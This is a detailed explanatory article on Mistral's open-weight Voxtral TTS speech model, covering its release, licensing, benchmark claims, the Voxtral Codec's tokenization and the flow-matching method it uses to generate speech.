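# Voxtral TTS: Mistral's open-weight voice-cloning speech model

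## What Mistral released in March 2026

In March 2026, the French company Mistral AI released Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech (TTS) model that produces speech in nine languages. In Mistral's hosted service, the model can imitate a particular person's voice from a recording a few seconds long. Mistral also published a downloadable version with 20 preset voices.

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. The company develops large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, and sells largely to businesses and public bodies that want to run AI on machines they control. When Voxtral TTS came out, VentureBeat put Mistral's valuation at $13.8 billion. By September 2026 the valuation was above €21 billion, after a €3 billion funding round that Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung led the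 round, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026).

### From preset voices to any voice

For decades, each synthetic voice required a different actor to read sentences in a studio for many hours. Engineers cut the recordings into short pieces, which software joined into new sentences.

WaveNet, a neural network that DeepMind presented in 2016, generated the sound wave directly. Later systems learned from many speakers at once, and a network trained on thousands of voices can imitate a new one from a short sample. Microsoft researchers showed this in January 2023 with VALL-E, which needed three seconds of speech. Imitating a voice this way, without further training on that speaker, is usually called zero-shot voice cloning. The sample is known as the reference recording, and Mistral calls it a voice prompt.

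### Terms that the claims depend on

Voxtral TTS handles both text and sound as tokens, which are units from a fixed set that a model takes in or produces. A text token is a word or part of a word, so "unmistakable" might become "un", "mistak" and "able". An audio token represents some property of a very short stretch of sound. Voxtral TTS uses 80-millisecond stretches, so ten seconds of speech is divided into 125 stretches.

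The model's largest component is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes each token based on the tokens around it. Speech software needs this because some English words are spelled the same but pronounced differently depending on context. A reader can tell from "yesterday" that "read" rhymes with "bed" in "I read it yesterday", and from "will" that it rhymes with "seed" in "I will read it tomorrow".

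Voxtral TTS has about four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), Mistral's launch announcement, lists 3.4 billion for the main transformer, 390 million for a second transformer that supplies the finer detail of the sound, and 300 million for the codec, which compresses audio into tokens and turns tokens back into audio. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, called it "a 3B model" when he spoke to VentureBeat, presumably because Mistral built it on an earlier language model, Ministral 3B.

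Developers also call these numbers weights. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for download, though the licence may still restrict their use and parts of the model may be missing. With an open-weight speech model, a university laboratory can generate audio on its own server instead of sending each sentence to the supplier, as a closed model requires. Some of the launch coverage, including SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases an open-weights ‘speaking’ AI model with Voxtral TTS* (2026), treated open weights and open source as the same thing. The Voxtral TTS download is not open source by the usual definition, because its licence does not allow commercial use.

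Latency is one of three measurements that come up repeatedly. It is the delay between sending text and receiving the first audio, and many companies call it time to first audio. If the first sound arrives a fifth of a second after a program sends a sentence, the latency is 200 milliseconds, however long the rest of the audio takes.

Real-time factor (RTF) is the generation time divided by the length of the audio, so a model that takes two seconds to make ten seconds of speech has an RTF of 0.2. Anything below 1 is faster than real time. Mistral's announcement gives the inverse, "≈9.7x", where higher is better. Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, the description that accompanies the download, gives the RTF as 0.103 and includes a note that one of the test scripts inverts the formula. The two figures agree, since 1 divided by 0.103 is about 9.7.

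Word error rate (WER) measures how intelligible generated speech is. A transcription system transcribes the speech, and the WER is the share of words it gets wrong. If the text was "Your appointment is on Tuesday the third of November" and the transcript has "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", one word in nine is wrong and the WER is 11%. Some errors may come from the transcription system itself, and a low WER doesn't show that the voice sounds pleasant or resembles a particular speaker.

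### The Voxtral line

Mistral's first Voxtral models took speech as input and produced text. Mistral released them on 15 July 2025, according to *Mistral Debuts Open-Source Voxtral for AI Speech Translation and Transcription* in the language-industry publication Slator. Voxtral Small had 24.3 billion parameters and Voxtral Mini 4.7 billion. Both could transcribe, translate and summarise recordings and answer questions about them. They could handle recordings of up to 40 minutes, according to the technical paper, *Voxtral* (Liu, 2025). Both came under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

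Voxtral Transcribe 2 followed on 4 February 2026, with two models described in Mistral's *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound* (2026). Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 works on finished recordings of up to three hours, and Mistral reported a WER of about 4% for it on FLEURS, a multilingual transcription test. Here WER measures the transcriber's own errors on human speech. Voxtral Realtime transcribes speech as it arrives, with a delay that developers can set below 200 milliseconds. Mistral published the Realtime weights under Apache 2.0 and offered the other model only through its API, a paid service that customers' programs use by sending requests to Mistral's servers.

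Voxtral TTS was Mistral's first text-to-speech model. The public probably first had access to it on 26 March 2026, though sources give different release dates. Mistral's announcement is dated 23 March, while *Models*, a list on the company's legal site, gives 25 March for "Voxtral Mini TTS", apparently the same model. SiliconANGLE reported the release as that day's news on 26 March, and Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* gives the same date. VentureBeat described a Thursday morning launch, and 26 March was a Thursday.

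The nine languages are English, French, German, Spanish, Dutch, Portuguese, Italian, Hindi and Arabic. Voxtral Transcribe 2 covers all of these plus Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian, so a system combining the two releases could transcribe a caller's Japanese but would have no Japanese voice for the reply. The two can work together in the nine shared languages. Slator reports that Mistral demonstrated live translation at a technical session on 2 April, in which Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime turned speech into text, the language model Mistral Large translated it, and Voxtral TTS produced the translated speech.

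Voxtral TTS was Mistral's latest speech model for about seven months. On 20 October 2026 the company launched Voxtral 3, a family of four models, along with a service for building voice agents, which take spoken requests, act on them through other software and answer aloud. Mistral's *Voxtral 3* lists transcription in 50 languages and, for the new speech model, Voxtral Mini TTS 3, more than 35 languages and 50 dialects. The price of generated speech fell from $16 to $13 per million characters.

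The French AI-review site Le Recul checked the licences and found that Voxtral 3 is also the first generation of the line with no downloadable model (*Voxtral 3*, 2026). Businesses can still arrange with Mistral's sales team to run the system on their own servers. On 31 October Mistral marked the March model as deprecated, and the model's documentation page, *Voxtral TTS*, now directs new projects to the successor. Deprecation does not affect copies already downloaded, and Voxtral TTS remains the only text-to-speech model whose weights Mistral has published.

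### The competitors

TechCrunch's launch report, reposted by BusinessGhana as *Mistral releases a new open source model*, placed Mistral in direct competition with ElevenLabs, Deepgram and OpenAI. ElevenLabs specialises in synthetic voices and does not release its weights. It sells access through subscriptions that VentureBeat says run from about $5 to more than $1,300 a month. Deepgram sells speech software to developers and is best known for transcription. Mistral had already compared itself with Deepgram's Nova transcription model in February. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells speech generation through an API alongside its language models.

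In its own comparisons, Mistral mostly compared Voxtral TTS with ElevenLabs products, particularly Flash v2.5 and Eleven v3. Flash v2.5 is fast, which suits live conversation, while Eleven v3 is slower and more expressive.

### The headline claims

The table lists Mistral's claims at launch, all of which need to be examined. The figures come from the company's announcement, except for the listener preference, which Slator reported from Mistral's own test.

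| Subject | Claim | Terms attached |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 4 billion parameters | Three components together |
| Languages | Nine | "Diverse dialects" within them |
| Reference recording | As little as 3 seconds | Hosted service only |
| Latency | 70 milliseconds | 10-second reference recording, 500 characters of text |
| Price | $0.016 per 1,000 characters | Hosted service only |
| Licence | CC BY-NC 4.0, which bars commercial use | Downloadable version |
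| Listener preference | 68.4% win rate against ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | Voice cloning; ties excluded |

A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which listeners chose a given model. Two rows apply only to the hosted service. Mistral charges for the use of its servers, which people who run the download do not use. The download works only with its preset voices because Mistral left out the encoder, the half of the codec that turns a new recording into tokens.

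At the rates Mistral published with the download, the model turns a 500-character text into about 40 seconds of speech. It produces the first sound after 0.07 seconds and finishes generating after a little over four seconds. The hosted service charges 0.8 cents for the same text.

Some launch coverage gave different figures from Mistral's announcement. VentureBeat and TechCrunch both reported a latency of 90 milliseconds and a speed of six times real time, while the announcement gives 70 milliseconds and 9.7 times. VentureBeat also reported slightly different listener preferences. A likely source for the latency and speed figures is an undated version of Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* hosted outside the company's site, which contains both. It looks like a draft, because it gives the price as "XXX per minute" and has a bracketed placeholder for a video. Nobody has confirmed where it came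 from. If it is genuine, Mistral was still planning to release the model under Apache 2.0 when it wrote that text, and chose the non-commercial licence late.

The published announcement is inconsistent about how long the reference recording should be. One passage says the model can adapt to a voice from "as little as 3s" of speech, but the description of the architecture specifies a voice prompt of 5 to 25 seconds. In the apparent draft, that range started at 3 seconds. After interviewing Stock, VentureBeat reported a minimum of five seconds, while TechCrunch reported "less than five".

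## How a recording is turned into tokens

Voxtral Codec, which Mistral trained from scratch, turns a reference recording into tokens before any other part of Voxtral TTS uses it. It also turns the tokens the model generates back into audio. If the codec's tokens cannot represent some feature of a voice, the rest of the system cannot recover it.

### From sound wave to frames

Digital audio is a list of samples, or measurements of the sound wave. The codec works with 24,000 samples a second on a single channel. In its technical paper, Mistral describes the encoder's work in these steps:

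1. The encoder cuts the recording into patches of 240 samples. Each patch lasts 10 milliseconds, so there are 100 a second.
2. A convolution, an operation that combines each patch with the few before it, turns every patch into 1,024 numbers.
3. Three blocks of layers each halve the rate, from 100 frames a second to 50, then 25, then 12.5.
4. A fourth block keeps the rate at 12.5 and reduces the 1,024 numbers to 292.

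Each block contains two transformer layers and a convolution. The transformer layers attend back over 16 frames in the first block, then 8, 4 and 2 in the next three. Every window covers 160 milliseconds, because the frames double in length each time the number in the window halves. The final output is 292 numbers for each 80-millisecond frame, which started as 1,920 samples.

The decoder reverses these steps. A convolution expands the 292 numbers to 1,024, four blocks bring the rate back up to 100 frames a second, and a last convolution turns each frame into 240 samples. Both halves of the codec are causal, meaning they use only the current and earlier frames, so the decoder can start producing sound before the rest of the sentence exists.

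### Two kinds of rounding

The 292 numbers can take any value, but a token has to come from a fixed set, so the encoder rounds them. It splits them into 256 semantic numbers and 36 acoustic numbers, then rounds each group differently.

The codec uses vector quantization for the semantic numbers. It has a codebook of 8,192 entries, each a row of 256 numbers learned in training. The encoder finds the entry closest to the frame's 256 semantic numbers and keeps only that entry's position. If entry 5,017 is the closest, the semantic token is 5,017, and the decoder later looks up the same row.

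Finite scalar quantization turns the acoustic numbers into tokens without a codebook. The encoder squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1 and rounds it to the nearest of 21 evenly spaced levels (−1, −0.9, −0.8 and so on), so 0.437 becomes 0.4. Each of the 36 numbers becomes its own token. Together they allow about 4 × 10⁴⁷ combinations per frame, far more than any codebook could list.

Rounding makes training harder because a small change in a number usually doesn't change the rounded value, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust the number. Mistral therefore applied the semantic rounding only half the time. For the acoustic numbers, it rounded 50% of samples, added random noise to 25% and left 25% unchanged. The noise went up to 1/21, about the size of the largest rounding error, so it would get the decoder used to slightly wrong values.

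Many other codecs use residual vector quantization, including Mimi, which the Paris laboratory Kyutai built for its conversational system Moshi. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (2026) explains that each codebook in this method encodes whatever the previous ones missed. According to *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, Mimi's developers found that when the semantic token comes first in this chain, making the first codebook better at distinguishing speech sounds reduces audio quality. They attributed this to the later codebooks having to work with what the first one leaves over, so they moved the semantic token out of the chain and ran it in parallel. Voxtral Codec has the same separation.

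The two codecs differ in their acoustic tokens. Mimi's are ordered, and a developer can drop the last few to save data. Voxtral's 36 have no order, and the codec has only one bitrate, but a model can produce all 36 together, as Voxtral TTS does when it generates speech.

### How much the tokens hold

Choosing one of 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, since 2¹³ is 8,192. Choosing one of 21 levels takes log₂ 21, or about 4.39 bits. With 12.5 frames a second, the bitrate is:

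12.5 × (13 + 36 × 4.39) ≈ 2,140 bits per second, or 2.14 kbps

Uncompressed 16-bit audio at the same sampling rate takes 24,000 × 16 bits a second, or 384 kbps, about 180 times as much as the compressed version. The semantic token makes up less than 8% of the compressed data, and the acoustic tokens make up the rest.

A 10-second recording becomes 125 frames containing 4,625 tokens, or about 2.7 kilobytes. A three-second recording, the minimum Mistral advertises for cloning a voice, is 37.5 frames long, which becomes 38 frames and 1,406 tokens if the encoder pads the last one. That gives the model about 800 bytes of information about the speaker, roughly as much data as a paragraph of plain text.

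### Training the semantic token to follow words

Nothing in a codec's basic design makes it put the words in one token and the voice in the others, so Mistral used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to steer its training towards that split. Whisper's encoder processes the sound, and its decoder writes the transcript one text token at a time. Mistral kept Whisper frozen, so training changed only the codec.

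Whisper transcribes each training recording, and the training procedure takes the hidden states and attention weights from its decoder. Each text token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that Whisper uses to pick the token. The attention weights show how much weight Whisper gives each moment of the recording for each text token.

The weights are needed because words vary in length. Whisper's encoder processes sound in 20-millisecond steps, according to *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a paper on word timing. Four steps make one codec frame, which lasts 80 milliseconds. Parallel units called attention heads compute the weights, but only some of them track the position of words. Mistral selected the heads that best match word timings, averaged their weights and converted the result to 12.5 frames a second. This gives a table, A, with a row for each text token and a column for each frame. If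 the word "Tuesday" lasts from 1.2 to 1.6 seconds, most of the weight in its row should fall on the five frames in that interval.

The training loss compares the codec's semantic numbers with Whisper's hidden states:

s(l) = Σ A(l, f) × z(f), summed over all frames f

loss = 1 − (1/L) × Σ cos(s(l), h(l)), summed over all L text tokens

Here z(f) is the semantic part of frame f after rounding, converted to the same size as Whisper's states. s(l) is the weighted sum of the frames that belong to text token l, and h(l) is the state in the last layer of Whisper's decoder. The cosine is the dot product of two rows divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the rows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a transcript has two tokens with cosines of 0.9 and 0.7, the loss is 0.2.

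With this method, Mistral needed neither human transcripts nor separate alignment software for the codec. The hidden states also hold more information than the finished transcript would. Mistral's examples are Whisper's confidence and the similarity between sounds.

The method depends on how well Whisper's attention locates words. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, found that most of the 384 attention heads in the medium-sized Whisper model are useless for this. They scored the predicted word endings on TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences, with a measure that penalises both missed and false boundaries. Whisper's default heads scored 41 out of 100 when an ending had to be within 50 milliseconds of the true one, and 67 when it had to be within 100 milliseconds. Using the correct answers to choose the best head for each recording raised the scores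 to 76 and 93. Mistral does not say which version of Whisper or which heads it used. If it chose well, most word endings are probably accurate to about one codec frame, although some frames at the edge of a word will have been trained towards the neighbouring word.

Whisper's errors also get into the training. When it mistakes one word for another, the training pulls the semantic token towards a word that nobody said. In *Beyond Transcription* (2025), Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues generated 700 recordings in which an unlikely word sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 (22%). The researchers designed these sentences to cause mistakes, so the rate in ordinary recordings should be much lower.

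### Whether the semantic token carries meaning

Mistral presents the use of Whisper as an improvement on earlier codecs. Mimi's developers trained their semantic token to match WavLM, a self-supervised model that learned from audio without transcripts. Mistral objects that such models represent the sound of speech more than its meaning.

*Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) gives good evidence for the objection. It compares pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", with near-synonyms, such as "dog" and "puppy". In every layer of every model tested, including WavLM, the words that sound alike had more similar representations. Near-synonyms were still closer than random pairs, so the representations captured some meaning.

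The evidence that a speech recogniser solves the problem is weaker. Mistral cites a Google benchmark, which Vashishth, Singh and colleagues (2024) presented in *STAB*. Three of the six tokenizers they compared are versions of Google's Universal Speech Model. The table shows the first, trained without a speech-recognition objective, and the second, trained with one:

| Test | Without recognition | With recognition |
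|---|---|---|
| WER when a language model transcribes from the tokens | 49.3% | 11.8% |
| Accuracy in identifying the speaker from the tokens | 53.0% | 16.3% |
| Token overlap, same sentence from two speakers | 15.8 | 36.6 |
| Token overlap, same sentence in two languages | 6.9 | 4.3 |

The first three rows support Mistral's choice. Tokens trained with recognition follow the words better and reveal less about the speaker, which is the separation of words from voice that Voxtral Codec needs. The last row is evidence against the idea that these tokens represent meaning. The recognition objective made the tokens less alike for sentences with the same meaning in different languages, such as "The cat is drinking the milk" and its German translation. Vashishth and colleagues suggest that this is because a recogniser has to write each language in its own script. The two versions in the table also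 used different rounding methods, so the recognition objective may not explain the whole difference.

In *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of synonyms and similar-sounding words on four codecs, including Mimi and Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio tokenizer, which Xiaomi trained partly on speech recognition. As in the earlier work, all four represented sound more than word meaning. The researchers also measured how closely the arrangement of speech tokens matched that of text tokens, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Mimi scored 0.329 and MiMo 0.122, both only slightly above the score for randomly shuffled pairs. Training on speech recognition was evidently not enough to make MiMo's tokens resemble text.

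Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, examined what Mimi's semantic token represents, using two TIMIT sentences, one spoken by 58 people and the other by 55. Knowing the token removed 84% of the uncertainty about which phoneme, or basic speech sound, the person was saying. Each phoneme was spread over about six tokens on average, and which token appeared varied with the sentence, so the token seems to record how a sound is pronounced in a particular context. The study covered only two sentences, but its result agrees with the other studies.

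They also found that semantic and acoustic tokens overlap substantially in what they encode. Each of Mimi's other seven codebooks removed between 56% and 67% of the uncertainty about the phoneme. When the researchers replaced every semantic token with the same constant value, the WER rose from 49% to 70% on eight sentences from one speaker, so some words were still recognisable from the acoustic tokens alone. Voxtral's acoustic tokens probably carry some of the words too, since nothing in the training Mistral describes prevents it.

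Voxtral Codec has not been tested this way. Outside researchers cannot run such a test on recordings because Mistral left the encoder out of the download. Whisper's encoder does capture some information about meaning that Voxtral Codec could learn from. Using the encoder's last layer, Glazer and colleagues could distinguish categories such as countries and clothing with an average accuracy of 86%, where guessing would give 50%. But Voxtral's encoder is poorly suited to reproducing what Whisper gets from a full sentence. By a rough estimate from the sizes of its windows and convolutions, each semantic token depends on less than two seconds of sound, all of it in the past.

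The token therefore most likely represents words and their pronunciation. Some researchers avoid the word "semantic" for this reason. *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (2026), for example, names such tokens after how developers make them. The label makes little practical difference for text-to-speech, because the user's text already contains the meaning, and the model needs tokens that specify which sounds to make.

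### Training the codec to sound natural

The codec also has to produce convincing audio. At first, Mistral trained it by comparing its output with the original sample by sample, and by comparing their spectrograms, which show how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. But an exact comparison penalises differences that no listener would notice, such as a tiny shift in timing, and can favour a dull average over a crisp sound that is slightly off.

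In the later stages, the codec learns mostly through adversarial training. Eight additional networks, called discriminators, learn to tell real recordings from the codec's reconstructions. Each examines the sound in windows of a different length, from about 3 to 96 milliseconds. The codec learns to make the discriminators' internal responses to its output match their responses to the original. As the discriminators get better at finding flaws, the codec has to remove subtler ones.

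Mistral multiplies the weight of the direct comparisons by 0.9999 at each training step, so it halves after about 6,900 steps and falls below 1% of its starting value after about 46,000. The discriminator and Whisper losses keep a weight of 1 throughout. Mistral says it tested each design decision separately but gives no figures, so readers can't tell how much the Whisper training or the unusual mix of rounding methods contributed.

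### The comparison with Mimi

Mistral compared Voxtral Codec with Mimi by having each codec compress and reconstruct recordings from Expresso, a dataset of speech in many styles, including whispering and laughing. Mimi can run with 8, 16 or 32 codebooks, and with 16 it has nearly the same bitrate as Voxtral Codec.

| Measure | Mimi, 8 codebooks | Mimi, 16 codebooks | Voxtral Codec | Mimi, 32 codebooks |
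|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitrate (kbps) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Mel distance (lower is better) | 0.702 | 0.618 | 0.545 | 0.552 |
| STFT distance (lower is better) | 1.177 | 1.100 | 0.982 | 1.040 |
| PESQ (higher is better) | 2.07 | 2.67 | 3.05 | 3.18 |
| ESTOI (higher is better) | 0.803 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.910 |
| WER (lower is better) | 11.75% | 11.01% | 10.66% | 10.25% |
| Speaker similarity (higher is better) | 0.672 | 0.829 | 0.843 | 0.902 |

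The two distances measure how far the reconstruction's spectrogram is from the original's. PESQ estimates how good the audio would sound to a listener, and ESTOI estimates how intelligible it would be. The WER compares a transcript of the reconstruction with a transcript of the original. Speaker similarity measures how close the voices in two recordings are, using numerical voice profiles.

Voxtral Codec is better on all six measures than Mimi with 16 codebooks, which has a similar bitrate. Full-rate Mimi, with 32 codebooks, uses twice as much data and is better than Voxtral on four measures, but Voxtral keeps a small lead on the two distance measures. Voxtral's PESQ score is about three-quarters of the way from 16-codebook Mimi's to full-rate Mimi's. Its score for speaker similarity, the measure most relevant to voice cloning, is only about a fifth of the way.

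In a listening test, Mistral's staff found the codec "comparable or better" than Mimi with 16 codebooks on speech, a more modest result than the table's. Mistral doesn't report how many people listened or how they scored the recordings.

Mimi dates from 2024 and was no longer the strongest codec available for comparison. In January 2026, two months before the Voxtral TTS release, Alibaba's Qwen Team published the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* and released a codec with the same frame rate, number of codebooks and codebook size as the 16-codebook version of Mimi. On 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, the Qwen codec scored 3.21 on PESQ against Mimi's 2.88, and 0.95 on speaker similarity against 0.87. Its lead over Mimi in speaker similarity was 0.08, compared with 0.014 for Voxtral Codec. These margins suggest that the Qwen codec preserves a speaker's voice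 more faithfully than Voxtral Codec at about the same bitrate, but they don't settle which is better because the two teams used different recordings.

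## How the model produces speech from text and a voice sample

Voxtral TTS generates speech one 80-millisecond frame at a time. For each frame, the main transformer, called the backbone, picks the semantic token, and a smaller transformer produces the 36 acoustic values. The semantic token and acoustic values then go back into the backbone as input for the next frame. Generation ends when the backbone picks an end-of-audio token instead of a semantic one.

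### The backbone and its input

Mistral gave the backbone the architecture of Ministral 3B and started training from that model's weights. The developer TrevorJS lists the exact version as Ministral-3-3B-Base-2512 in *Voxtral TTS Q4 GGUF*. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral derived that model from the larger Mistral Small 3.1 by removing some layers, narrowing others, and training what remained to imitate the larger model. Mistral repeated these steps to produce models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters.

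A backbone that starts as a language model can already use context. In *dots.tts Technical Report*, Lian, Li and colleagues (2026) describe another speech model built on a text model, developed by the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They credit the text model with better prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and better handling of text such as numbers and abbreviations. But they report that such a system needs far more paired speech and text than one that receives phonemes.

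The backbone's input begins with the reference recording, followed by the text. Each of the 37 tokens in an audio frame has its own lookup table. The model takes one row of 3,072 numbers from each table and adds the 37 rows, so each frame takes up one position in the input instead of 37.

Because the text comes before the generated speech, the backbone already has access to the whole text when it generates the first frame, so a question mark at the end of a sentence can affect how the first word sounds.

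### One frame, step by step

Suppose the text is "Your appointment is on Tuesday the third of November" and the model has generated 15 frames, or 1.2 seconds of speech. It produces the sixteenth frame as follows:

1. The backbone passes the fifteenth frame through its 26 layers, which also draw on the reference recording, the text and the earlier frames. The result is a hidden state, h, of 3,072 numbers.
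2. A further layer turns h into 8,193 scores, one for each semantic token and one for the end-of-audio token. The model picks the token with the highest score.
3. The flow-matching transformer takes h and 36 random numbers, and turns the random numbers into 36 acoustic values.
4. The software clips each value to the range from −1 to 1 and rounds it to one of the codec's 21 levels.
5. The codec's decoder receives the 37 tokens and turns them into sound. The backbone receives them too, as its next input.

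Some of these details come from the code that vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, published for Voxtral TTS. A caption in Mistral's paper shows the semantic token going into the flow-matching transformer, but the main text says that only the hidden state does, and the code confirms this. The acoustic values therefore don't depend directly on which semantic token the model picked. This does no harm as long as the model always picks the highest-scoring token, because the hidden state also determines that token.

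Two readings of the same sentence can differ because, in vLLM's code, the acoustic values start from random numbers and, after rounding, influence every later frame. The documentation of SGLang-Omni, another program for running the model, describes generation as deterministic because it doesn't choose tokens at random, but this is true only of the semantic token for a given h. A conversion for the speech program CrispASR lets users fix the random seed to make the output repeatable.

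Rounding in step 4 also corrects some small errors before they can affect the next frame. Lian and colleagues note that models that never round feed each small error back into themselves, and they call the resulting build-up the main problem with such models.

According to Mistral, the model can generate up to two minutes of speech at a time, which is 1,500 frames. For longer texts, the hosted service generates several passages and combines them.

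### Flow matching

Acoustic values are hard to predict because the same words, in the same voice, can sound slightly different each time. Suppose one of the 36 values in some context is 0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half. A network trained to minimise the squared error of a single prediction would output 0, a value that never occurs in that context.

Flow matching avoids this by starting from random noise and moving it gradually towards a realistic value. The network learns which way to move, and how fast, from any point along the way. In the formulas below, x₀ is the noise, x₁ is the real value and t runs from 0 to 1:

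x(t) = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × x₁

target velocity = x₁ − x₀

loss = ‖v(x(t), t, h) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Here v is the velocity the network predicts, and the double bars mean the loss sums the squared errors of all 36 numbers.

Mistral's paper uses the labels x₀ and x₁ inconsistently. In the architecture description, x₀ is the noise, but in the training section, x₁ is the noise and x₀ is the real data. This is almost certainly a notation error, because combining the training formula with the generation procedure as printed would move values away from speech. vLLM's code and the formulas in *dots.tts Technical Report* both start from noise at x₀.

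In a training example with one number, if the real value is 0.4 and the noise is −1.2, the target velocity is 0.4 − (−1.2) = 1.6. At t = 0.25, the point on the line between them is 0.75 × (−1.2) + 0.25 × 0.4 = −0.8. The network receives −0.8, the time 0.25 and the hidden state, and should output 1.6. If it outputs 1.3, the squared error is 0.09.

During generation there is no real value to aim for, so the model relies on the predicted velocity. Voxtral TTS uses the Euler method, which takes the current velocity, moves in that direction for a short time and then asks for a new velocity. With eight steps, each covers an eighth of the time:

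x(t + 1/8) = x(t) + v × 1/8

If the velocity stayed at 1.6, each step would add 0.2 and take the number from −1.2 to 0.4. The velocity usually changes along the way because several real values are possible. Training pushes the network towards the average velocity of all the lines through a given point. The table shows how a perfectly trained network handles the earlier case, where the real value is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. The starting noise is 0.8.

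| Step | Time | Value before | Average real value ahead | Velocity | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.70 | 0.03 | −0.77 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.07 | −0.72 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.51 | 0.12 | −0.63 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.21 | −0.46 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.625 | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
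| 8 | 0.875 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

At first both outcomes are equally likely, and the value drifts towards 0, midway between them. By the sixth step 0.5 has become much more likely, and the last two steps move the value up to it. Starting from −0.8 mirrors this path and ends at −0.5. Across many random starts, the method produces each value about half the time and never settles on the useless average.

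The number of steps matters. In the same example, after two steps the value ends at 0.19, which never occurs in the data, while after four it ends at 0.48, which rounds to the correct level of 0.5.

Mistral found a similar pattern in the full model, where raising the number of steps from two to eight clearly improved the automatic scores. Going beyond eight improved speaker similarity only marginally and made the WER slightly worse. TrevorJS tried eight, four and three steps on a compressed copy of the model, using the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." Whisper transcribed it perfectly every time, and three steps took almost 40% less time than eight. Testing one easy sentence can't show whether the voice became less natural or less like the speaker, which are the qualities most likely to suffer.

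### The second transformer

The transformer that predicts the velocity has three layers, each as wide as the backbone's. Its input has three positions, which hold the hidden state, the time and the 36 current values. Mistral used a separate layer to bring each one to the same scale, and found that this worked better than a common method that uses the time and the hidden state to adjust the network's internal scaling.

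This transformer processes each frame separately, with no direct access to earlier ones, so the hidden state has to carry the information that keeps the voice consistent across frames.

Voxtral TTS also uses classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that strengthens the influence of the input. In training, Mistral replaced the hidden state with zeros 10% of the time, so the network also learned what speech sounds are like in general, whatever the text or speaker. During generation, each step computes one velocity with the hidden state and one without it, then combines them:

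v = α × v(with h) + (1 − α) × v(without h)

With α = 1, guidance has no effect. Mistral uses α = 1.2, so if the two velocities are 0.5 and 0.1, the result is 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. This moves the value slightly further in the direction set by the text and voice. Higher values of α improved nearly all the automatic scores, but Mistral's listeners found that the speech followed the reference recording too closely and lacked emotions implied by the text.

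Published guidance scales are not always comparable. Lian and colleagues also report a scale of 1.2, but their formula applies it only to the difference between the two velocities, so it has the same effect as an α of 2.2 in Mistral's formula.

Mistral's launch announcement says that the flow-matching transformer runs 16 function evaluations per frame, while its technical paper says eight. Guidance probably explains the difference. The paper adds that guidance requires two passes for each evaluation, so eight steps would make 16 passes. Mistral hasn't said that it arrived at 16 this way, but *dots.tts Technical Report* similarly describes ten steps with guidance as 20 evaluations. The CrispASR conversion describes eight points in time with seven intervals between them, which would make 14 passes, but Mistral's stated step size of 1/8 implies eight intervals.

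Applying guidance only to the smaller transformer limits the extra computation, because the backbone still runs once per frame. Mistral still identifies the smaller transformer as the bottleneck. It processes three positions 16 times per frame, which takes about five times as much arithmetic as the backbone does, by a rough estimate from the sizes of the two networks.

### The two methods Mistral rejected

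Mistral tried two other ways to produce the acoustic tokens. Both treat the 21 levels as a small vocabulary and select from it.

The first alternative to flow matching follows MaskGIT, an image generator that starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds. For each frame, the network has to process 36 acoustic positions and two more for the information that guides them, a total of 38 compared with three for flow matching.

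The second is a depth transformer, the method Kyutai used in Moshi. It generates the tokens within a frame one after another, so each can depend on those before it. With Voxtral's codec, a second of speech would need 450 sequential steps. Flow matching needs 100, because its eight steps update all 36 values together and the two guidance passes can run at the same time.

According to Mistral, both methods worked reasonably well, but listeners rated flow matching higher, especially for expressiveness. Mistral gives no scores or number of listeners, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was. The result is plausible because the codec's levels are points on a scale, where 0.4 is much closer to 0.5 than to −1. Flow matching uses that order directly, while a network that treats the levels as separate labels has to learn it. The savings in computation are easier to verify because they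 follow from the number of tokens.

### Pretraining on machine-made transcripts

Each training example contains a reference clip, the text of a second clip, and the second clip's audio, which the model learns to produce, with special markers between the parts. Mistral transcribed the audio with its own Voxtral Mini Transcribe, which let it train on recordings that had no transcripts. It describes the data only as "a large speech dataset". By comparison, Lian and colleagues used 1.5 million hours of audio, and the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* describes using more than 5 million hours of speech.

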